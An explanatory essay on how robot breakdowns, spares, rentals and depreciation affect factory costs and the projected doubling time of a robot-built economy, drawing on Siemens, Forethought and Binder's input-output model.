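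Siemens estimates in *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* that an hour of unplanned downtime costs $2.3 million in a large car plant and $36,000 in a plant that makes everyday consumer goods. Plants took an average of 81 minutes to recover from a stoppage, up from 49 minutes five years earlier. Siemens partly blames a loss of skilled maintenance staff and slow deliveries of spare parts.

At those rates, an 81-minute stoppage costs about $49,000 in the consumer-goods plant. A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour for 7,300 hours a year saves at most $219,000, so five such stoppages would cancel a year's savings even if the robot were free. In the car plant, one stoppage would cost about $3.1 million, or about 14 years of savings.

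These figures probably overstate the usual loss. Siemens, which sells software for predicting breakdowns, based them on 181 interviews, mainly at large companies. They count lost revenue, some of which a plant can recover by working overtime, and a single robot does not often stop an entire car plant. But even a tenth of the estimated cost would exceed the repair bill for most breakdowns.

### Buffers, spare robots and human cover

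A factory can prevent most of these losses by keeping a stopped robot from stopping its neighbours. One way is to keep a buffer of part-finished goods between stations, so that the stations downstream can carry on during the repair. There must also be empty space upstream for goods to pile up, and the repaired station has to run faster than the rest of the line to refill the buffer.

Suppose a line makes 60 items an hour. A buffer needs 81 items to cover an 81-minute stop. If each item is worth $50, the buffer ties up about $4,000, which is trivial. If each is a half-built car worth $20,000 (both values are invented), it ties up $1.6 million and a lot of floor space. Covering a 24-hour repair would take 1,440 items. Buffers therefore work well for stuck robots and cheap products, but poorly for broken robots or cars. Siemens notes that they also add storage and management costs.

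Spare robots are a better way to handle breakdowns. If each robot is available 95.4% of the time, a line that needs 50 can own 57 and have enough working robots 99.6% of the time. Seven spares at $30,000 each cost $210,000, or $70,000 a year over three years. The spares add about 19 cents to each hour of robot work on the line and cost little more than one of the consumer-goods stoppages. At $100,000 per robot, they add 64 cents an hour.

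A spare must be on site and ready to take over. If swapping it in takes 15 minutes, the line with a breakdown every 10 hours runs about 98% of the time instead of 29%, and a buffer of 15 items could cover the swap. A spare from elsewhere is much less useful. Under the best plan in its *Service & Support Plans*, RobotLAB promises to ship a replacement within 72 hours, which may suit a restaurant but would leave a line idle for days.

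Spares are also less worthwhile for a robot that works alone. Segreto considered buying a third robot for the sorting station and found that it would cost about $10,000 a year to recover about $10,000 of lost output. A single station needs its own spare, while 50 stations can share seven, and a stop at a single station doesn't leave anyone else idle.

A person can also take over, which is easier with humanoids than with fixed arms because a station that suits a humanoid usually suits a human too. At a $30 wage, one person on call for 50 robots costs 60 cents per robot hour. Over 7,300 hours that is $219,000 a year, about three times the cost of the seven spares, but the person can also free stuck robots and pick up dropped parts. If each incident takes two minutes and the line completes one cycle a minute, that person spends about 10% of the time on incidents when stations succeed 99.9% of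 the time, but could not keep up if they succeeded only 99% of the time.

Finding people to cover for robots gets harder as automation advances. A plant that has replaced most of its workers has fewer people who know the jobs, and those who remain will be out of practice. The cheapest arrangement for most lines is probably a few spares for breakdowns, small buffers for short stops, and somebody nearby.

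### Renting moves the repair risk

A company that doesn't want to risk buying a robot that wears out early can rent one by the hour or month, which the industry calls robots as a service. Brightpick, which rents out warehouse robots, includes preventive and emergency maintenance in its fee and guarantees uptime and throughput. Its contracts last at least three years, and on-site support staff cost extra.

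The customer still pays for upkeep through the rent, but the supplier bears the risk that upkeep costs more than expected. *Profit Maximization for a Robotics-as-a-Service Model* (Lee and Aswani, 2025) models a supplier whose robot wears with every job and becomes more likely to fail during the next one. The supplier can keep renting the robot out or replace it early, but if it fails, the supplier pays for the failure as well as a new robot. Some jobs cause more wear than others, so the supplier has reason to turn down rough work that doesn't pay enough.

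Suppliers can carry this risk more easily because they own many robots. If a robot fails four times a year on average and failures are random, a customer who owns one has about a 5% chance of eight or more failures in a year. A supplier with 1,000 of these robots will almost always have between 3,800 and 4,200 failures. But owning more robots doesn't protect a supplier against a design fault, which affects the whole fleet at once. A young company that has set its rents too low could go out of business and leave its customers without repairs.

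Rental fees also hint at how long suppliers need their robots to last. According to eWeek, the home humanoid NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, so its maker, 1X, would need about 40 months of fees to collect the purchase price. A robot that wore out after two years would bring in only about $12,000.

An employer who rents a robot at $20 an hour, near the middle of the range that RethinkX reports, needs it to work at two-thirds of human speed to match the cost per task of a $30-an-hour worker. At $30 an hour, the robot has to work as fast as the worker, not counting any cost of supervision.

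The supplier might not cover the cost of a stopped line. If a contract only refunds the rent for lost hours, a consumer-goods plant losing $36,000 an hour might get back $30 of that. Morgan Lewis' *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse Agreements* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises the parties to agree on uptime commitments, response and repair times, and maintenance windows in advance. A supplier that promised to pay for lost production would have to charge much more, or keep its own spares and technicians at the plant.

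## Whether wear slows an economy of robots building robots

If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need, the economy could grow very fast. Some forecasts have automated industry doubling about once a year. But such an economy must first replace whatever wears out, and only the remaining output makes it bigger. In the simplest model:

growth rate = yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

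Capital means robots and all other equipment and buildings, and the model assumes that owners reinvest all output. Suppose each dollar of capital produces a dollar of new capital a year. If capital lasts ten years on average, a tenth of it wears out each year, so the growth rate is 0.9 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or 0.77 years. With a two-year life, doubling takes 1.4 years. With a one-year life, replacement uses up all the output and the economy does not grow.

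| Average life | Growth rate | Doubling time | Doubling time if every machine lasts exactly that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.9 | 0.77 years | 0.69 years |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 0.87 years | 0.70 years |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 0.87 years |
| 1.5 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0 | Never | Never |

The last column is more favourable because the formula assumes that new machines are as likely to wear out as old ones. If machines fail only at the end of their lives, a fast-growing economy has few failures, since most of its machines are young. But capital still has to last longer than its payback time, which is a year in this example. This payback time is much longer than the six weeks Binder calculates for a robot alone, because it includes the factories, machine tools and power plants.

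### Two estimates that leave out wear

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, estimates the doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run the machines, and both give about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note says billions, apparently by mistake). At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much capital as they already have. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. They also expect the benefit of running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human labour.

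This method does not subtract wear, because value added is a gross figure. Output per dollar of capital is 0.48 a year. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would be 38% a year and the doubling time 1.8 years, slightly less than the method's estimate of two years. The results are close because the method also leaves out the output of capital added along the way, which roughly offsets the omission of wear. If AI doubled output but harder use also doubled wear to 20% a year, the doubling time would be about 0.9 years, still close to the method's estimate for doubled output.

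In their second method, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work day and night and AI would direct it as well as the best human workers direct themselves. It would then earn $240,000 a year and, if it cost $100,000, pay for itself in five months.

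This method leaves out the robot's wear and upkeep. If the robot lasted three years and its yearly maintenance cost a third of its price, as Todd assumes, the five months would become seven. If it lasted only one year, the five months would become 11.

Davidson and Hadshar add the cost of new factories. A factory's owner may recover its cost over ten years, so the price of a robot today includes only a small share of it. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would have to recover the cost ten times as fast. They raise their estimate to one to two years to account for this and for the difficulty of building factories quickly, then lower it to about one year because they expect AI to make engineering cheaper. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

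Both methods also assume that nobody consumes any of the output. In the comments under *The Industrial Explosion*, one of the authors acknowledged this and said that doubling would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80% of output, as they do now. Wear makes the delay longer. In the simple model with a ten-year life, reinvesting a fifth of output gives a growth rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and a doubling time of about seven years, nine times as long as when all output is reinvested. With a five-year life, the economy would not grow at all.

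### Binder's input-output model

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Binder, subtracts wear industry by industry. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. The calculation has five steps:

1. The 2017 tables divide the American economy into 398 industries. They give the steel, electricity and other goods that each industry uses up to make a dollar of output.
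2. Other government data give the machines and buildings each industry holds for every dollar of yearly output.
3. Each type of capital wears out at its own rate. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2% to 4%.
4. Robots and computers replace the workers. Every industry rents computing for all its labour and buys robots, at $30,000 each, for its physical labour.
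5. With consumption set to zero, Binder finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together when they reinvest everything.

At that fastest rate, the following holds for every good in the economy:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital held

With only one good, this model reduces to the simple one. Suppose a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and needs 60 cents of capital, a tenth of which wears out each year. After subtracting the materials and 6 cents to replace worn-out capital, 44 cents remain for new capital, so the growth rate is 0.44 ÷ 0.60, or about 73% a year.

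The table gives Binder's growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. At full production, plants use their idle machines during existing shifts. In an emergency such as a war, they run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and at 168 hours a week they run without any stops.

| How hard plants work | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
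|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, but these rates are upper limits. More expensive mining and energy, along with the time it takes to build factories, lower the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.59. If people also consume a plausible share of the output, the rate falls to 0.32, which means doubling every 2.2 years.

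### Wear that rises with use

A machine that runs all night should wear out sooner, but the depreciation rates in the model are fixed per year. The government estimates them from the ages at which owners retire their equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore also considers depreciation that rises in proportion to output. The growth rate then falls by about 2.5 percentage points in the emergency case and about 9 points at 168 hours a week. With free labour, this lengthens the doubling time by about nine days in the emergency case and about 13 days at 168 hours a week.

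The effect is small because most capital in the model wears out slowly. If the economy is treated as a single industry, the two losses imply average depreciation of only about 7% or 8% a year. Some of that depreciation comes from owners replacing outdated rather than worn-out machines, which would not happen in a model with no new technology. Structures also rust and weather at much the same rate however hard people use them.

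The figures come from mature, well-maintained equipment, and hastily designed machines could wear out faster. If average depreciation tripled to about 23% a year, the emergency growth rate would fall from 0.79 to roughly 0.64, and doubling would take about 1.1 years instead of 0.88. That loss is much bigger than Binder's, but growth would still be very fast.

### Robots that last a year, or a month

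Binder's appendix treats robot bodies as equipment that each industry owns. It gives their price, parts and power use, but not how long they last. If robot bodies wore out like other equipment, they would last five to ten years. That is optimistic, given that Todd assumes three years and Musk worries about one month.

Much shorter robot lives would have a limited effect, because robots are a small part of this economy. In the fastest-growing mix, construction and machinery together make up about 37% of output, and robot manufacturing makes up 1.4%. A $30,000 robot running around the clock at human speed can do the work of about four full-time employees, so an industry needs to spend little on robots compared with its other capital.

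Fast growth also makes durability less valuable. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, a dollar tied up in a robot could have earned 80 cents a year elsewhere. The yearly cost of owning a robot, as a share of its price, is the growth rate plus depreciation. This is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for a robot that lasts five years and 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for one that lasts a year. Cutting a robot's life from five years to one therefore raises the yearly cost only 1.8 times, and robot manufacturing rises from 1.4% to about 2.5% of output.

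A one-industry version of the model shows how far this goes. Suppose each dollar of ordinary capital comes with 3.6 cents of robots and 2.4 cents of computers, and the computers lose 20% of their value a year. The growth rate *g* then depends on the robots' depreciation *d*:

0.85 = g + 0.036 × (g + d) + 0.024 × (g + 0.2)

The 0.85 is Binder's emergency rate with free labour. The formula reproduces his 0.79 for robots that last five years and his 0.46 for tenfold costs, so it should also be a fair guide to shorter lives. The table also covers robots that work at a quarter of human speed, which means the economy needs four times as many.

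| Robot's life | Doubling time at human speed | Doubling time if four times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.88 years | 0.99 years |
| 1 year | 0.91 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 months | 1.05 years | 3.0 years |
| 1 month | 1.8 years | The economy shrinks |

If robots work at human speed but last only a year, wear delays each doubling of the economy by less than two weeks. Growth stops only if they last about two weeks. Wear is a much bigger problem if the robots are slow, because the economy has to replace more of them. Slow robots that lasted a month would never produce enough to sustain the economy.

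Spare parts have a similar effect to a shorter robot life. At Todd's rate of a third of the robot's price each year, they lower the growth rate by about one percentage point. The million-mile car implies a rate of 220% of the price each year, which would lower growth by about seven points.

Other limits look more serious. The growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.60 if buildings and other structures took a year to become productive, and to 0.45 if the economy ran on solar power with batteries. A commenter under *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect the energy needed to make another, which would hold back a solar-powered economy even if its robots never broke. Another reader replied that better technology could shorten the time, since some plants double in a few days.

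### How much downtime could cost

The gap between Binder's emergency and 168-hour cases gives an upper limit on how much ordinary downtime slows growth. Plants in the emergency case still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, while those in the 168-hour case never do. Eliminating these stops would raise the growth rate from 0.79 to 1.26 and shorten the doubling time by about four months, from 0.88 years to 0.55. Breakdowns cause only part of the downtime, so eliminating them alone would save less time.

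In the one-industry calculation, a plant in the emergency case produces about 64% as much as one that never stops, so the one-year doubling time already allows for a lot of lost production. A factory whose robots were available 95% of the time would stay within that allowance if its other equipment were reasonably reliable.

Wear might slow growth more where a production line stops whenever one robot breaks. Without spares, a line of 50 robots runs 29% of the time if each robot has a mean time between failures of 500 hours and takes 24 hours to repair. If every plant in the economy produced 29% of its maximum, the economy would grow at a rate of about 0.33 per year and double in about two years. This would slow growth more than replacing robots every three months, because a broken robot also leaves expensive machines and buildings idle. Spare robots would prevent most of this loss, and at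 1.4% of output the economy could afford plenty of them.

### Building things to wear out

A fast-growing economy might choose less durable capital. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, discusses why such an economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. At a growth rate of 0.8, the economy becomes about 55 times larger in five years. A building put up today would by then be a tiny part of the capital stock, so spending extra to make it last 30 years makes little sense.

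Suppose a factory building costs $100 million and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $70 million and lasts five. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable building costs about $8 million a year and the flimsy one $17.5 million. At a growth rate of 0.8, the flimsy building is cheaper, at $70 million a year compared with $83 million, even though the owner has to replace it six times as often.

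In a later part of the series, Binder estimates that redesigning capital this way could raise the growth rate from about 0.68 to nearly 0.85. The estimate is rough because the limits on how far each kind of equipment could change came from an AI model, with no measurements to support them. Some equipment also can't become much cheaper and still do its job, such as a foundation that has to hold up a building or a power line that has to carry current.

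The argument applies to robots too. A maker might use weaker gears if that lowered the price enough. But a cheap building that lasts five years may need little attention, while a cheap robot may break down every week. Disposable capital works best when it needs little repair before it is scrapped, because frequent repairs take labour and stop the machines around it.

### If people still have to do the repairs

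The main objection to all these estimates is that they assume the repair problem is solved. In Binder's model, robots replace all workers, including mechanics. *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that robots will do maintenance and change tools faster than human crews, but it offers no evidence that they can. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder confirms that he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is complete. His low cost of wear is therefore the cost of making replacements when labour to fit them is cheap and plentiful.

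If people still did the repairs, a growing economy would need more technicians, both for robots and for other machinery, which makes up far more of the capital. The number of robots they could maintain would grow only as fast as training added technicians and better design reduced the repair work per robot. If the number of technicians rose by 20% a year and repair hours per hour of robot work fell by 20% a year, the fleet could grow by 50% a year and double every 1.7 years.

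A shortage of technicians might not slow growth immediately. If robots worked at human speed and needed 0.02 hours of repair per working hour, the entire human workforce could maintain enough of them to support about 50 times today's output. At Binder's emergency growth rate, the economy would take five years to reach that limit. If only one worker in 20 became a technician, the limit would be 2.5 times today's output, and the economy would reach it in just over a year.

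The economists Jones and Tonetti show how such a limit could slow growth across the economy. In their model, tasks that people still do are "weak links", because more output from automated tasks can't fully make up for a shortage of these tasks. Automation makes the model's output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be if growth did not accelerate. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated. The figures are weak evidence about timing, but the mechanism fits repair well, since a robot with a broken knee is useless until somebody replaces the knee.

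A critic in the comments under *The Industrial Explosion* made a similar point using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow part of a process limits how much speeding up the rest can help. The critic's example was raw materials, since new mines take years to open. One of the authors replied that the number of robots could still double every year. If a mine takes three years to build, the economy can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That answer works because robots can build mines, so it doesn't apply to technicians until robots can do repairs.

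Another commenter thought breakdowns would hardly matter because a broken machine could go to a nearby factory for repair. This would save travel, but somebody would still have to take the machine apart. Automating that work could take time because, as the same commenter pointed out, real workplaces depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which screw to tighten before starting a particular machine, and an AI would have to learn it on the job.

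Outside money could keep an automated sector growing before it can maintain itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers investors who divert part of the existing economy's output into such a sector each year. If the sector can grow on its own, it eventually stops needing them. If its machines wear out faster than it can replace them, it grows only until the investment covers the losses. For example, a sector that shrank by 50% a year on its own and received $100 billion a year would level off at $200 billion of capital. So rapid growth paid for by investors would not show that robots could sustain an economy.

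A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems fair on upkeep. The model gives good reason to think an economy could keep up with replacing short-lived robots, provided they work quickly and other robots can repair them.
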